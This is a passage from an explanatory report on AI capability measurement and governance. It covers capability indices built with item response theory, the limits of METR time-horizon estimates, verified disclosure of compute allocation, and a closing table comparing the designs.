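Keeping test questions private prevents memorisation, but the test can still become too easy. A model that scores 97.6% on about 42 problems has missed one, so a far stronger model could solve only one more. Epoch has also started collecting unsolved research problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers can't train on solutions that nobody has found, but there are few such problems, and each loses this advantage once it is solved.

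### Merging many tests into one index

A developer that wants to raise its score on a capability index has to do well on many tests. If the index is a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a developer that gains 20 points on one benchmark by training on its questions raises the average by only half a point.

Real indices usually weight the tests by how informative they are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a mathematics index with a method from educational testing called item response theory:

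P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly when a is 1, and a 95% chance when a is 3.

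Because the method estimates difficulty, it can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. It can also reveal gaming. If a model's other results predict a score of 55% on a benchmark and it gets 85%, a tester has reason to look for leaked questions, although the model might just be specialized in that area. But a correct answer to a question with a discrimination of 3 counts three times as much as one with a discrimination of 1, so a developer could gain more for the same effort by concentrating on the tests with the highest discrimination.

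Averaging benchmark scores reduces only the errors that differ between benchmarks. Suppose leaked questions and lucky guesses inflate scores on 25 benchmarks by independent amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in the average would have a standard deviation of only 2 points. But if all 25 benchmarks reward the same narrow skill and overstate general ability by 10 points, the average will also overstate it by 10 points.

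Three of Epoch's measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. A fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Even so, the main indices may well overstate progress on tasks that are harder to check.

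The Epoch Capabilities Index also has substantial uncertainty in the scores of the top models. In December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. A law with a threshold of 153 would have covered Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2, though it was unclear from the scores which was more capable. Gemini 3 Pro's interval is almost 7 points wide. Anthropic measured progress of about 15 points a year on its own version of the index before Mythos Preview, and at that rate the interval spans close to half a year of progress.

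### When the scale runs out

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long tasks take skilled people, then finding the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. This works well if the model fails many of the longer tasks. If it succeeds at most of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the four-hour tasks in a test, and the 20 longest tasks take eight hours each. One or two results can then greatly change the estimate from the usual S-shaped curve, which is fitted to task length measured in doublings.

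| Eight-hour tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 16 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 26 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 108 hours |

METR's real estimates use many more tasks and are less fragile, but they have the same weakness. Its suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, of which only 31 took people more than eight hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a safety rule had applied to models with a horizon of 24 hours or more, nobody could have determined whether it covered this model.

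The estimate was uncertain because the test had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model, not because anyone had gamed it. METR can add longer tasks, but these are expensive. If three experts each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing that task costs $12,000, and timing 50 such tasks costs $600,000. By the time they are ready, testing the newest models may require even longer tasks.

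A regulator should decide in advance what to do when a test is too easy to measure a model's capability precisely. One sensible rule would be to treat the model as above the threshold whenever the upper end of its uncertainty interval is above it. Developers would then have a reason to help pay for harder tests, because a more precise result could show that their model is below the threshold and exempt them from the duties that apply above it.

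### Verified disclosure of compute use

Governments could also measure the inputs to AI research instead of its outputs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland sees this as a first step towards slowing AI development, since companies could later agree to limit the share of computing power they use for research on more capable models.

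*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how it could work. A company would log every job on its chips, with the person or customer responsible, the type of chip, the time and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the hours to a common unit, because new chips do more work per hour than old ones. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The paper's invented example follows.

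| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the jobs it can see match the published shares, and that there are no chips it can't see. Outside estimates could help the auditor detect missing chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers uses, including what it rents. If such an estimate could be wrong by 25%, it might reveal that a company had left out half its chips, but not a tenth.

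It is harder to decide what counts as capabilities research. Research that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Suppose companies agree to use no more than 20% of their compute for capabilities research, and one of them uses 15% for research that clearly counts and 10% for teaching its model to follow instructions. Its total is 25% if the instruction-following research counts, which breaks the limit, and 15% if it doesn't. The limit is meant to make companies shift compute from capabilities to other research, but this company could meet it by relabelling the instruction-following research, and its managers might sincerely believe the label.

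Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that they can't draw a sharp line. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because companies should be able to use the remaining compute for safety research, and because they want outsiders to keep access to the models. Their broad definition has a similar drawback on a smaller scale, because a company near its limit has a reason to do less safety research if research that also improves capabilities uses up its allowance.

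Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company didn't count as capabilities research, with large projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in this group was mislabelled, the chance that the sample would include no mislabelled projects is 4%. If 2% was mislabelled, the chance is 55%. Readers would therefore catch large-scale relabelling, provided they could recognise it from a description.

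Outside monitoring is still mostly a plan. Anthropic published figures on its own compute allocation on September 17, 2026, the day Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) appeared. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these figures, with about as much access as its internal risk teams. The company expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down, so the current ones are a useful baseline. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit wouldn't withstand strong pressure to cheat, but further checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% could actually be using 26%. Nobody has tested this estimate on a company with a strong reason to mislead the auditor.

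### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks of auditors | Auditors who try to please their clients | Higher fees and an agency to run the system | Strong for Indian factories, untested in AI |
| Ban on pay that depends on the result | Companies that buy a favourable report | Low | Weak, because auditors still want to be rehired |
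| Evaluators funded by donations | Dependence on clients' money | Donors' money, and access only by invitation | A few published cases, including critical ones |
| Held-out questions | Memorised answers | Outsiders can't easily find faulty questions | Good: GSM1k found clear drops for some models |
| Rotating questions with anchor items | Leaks and tests that become too easy | Constant writing of new questions, and errors in linking versions | Long use in schools, little direct evidence for AI |
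| Capability index | Gaming of a single benchmark | Shared biases and scores that are hard to interpret | Sound in theory; few direct tests against deliberate gaming |
| Time horizon | Scores with no natural unit | Long, expensive tasks | Useful until models solve most of the longest tasks |
| Verified compute disclosure | Research that outsiders can't see | Detailed logs, auditors and disputes over categories | Weak: proposals and one company's voluntary figures |
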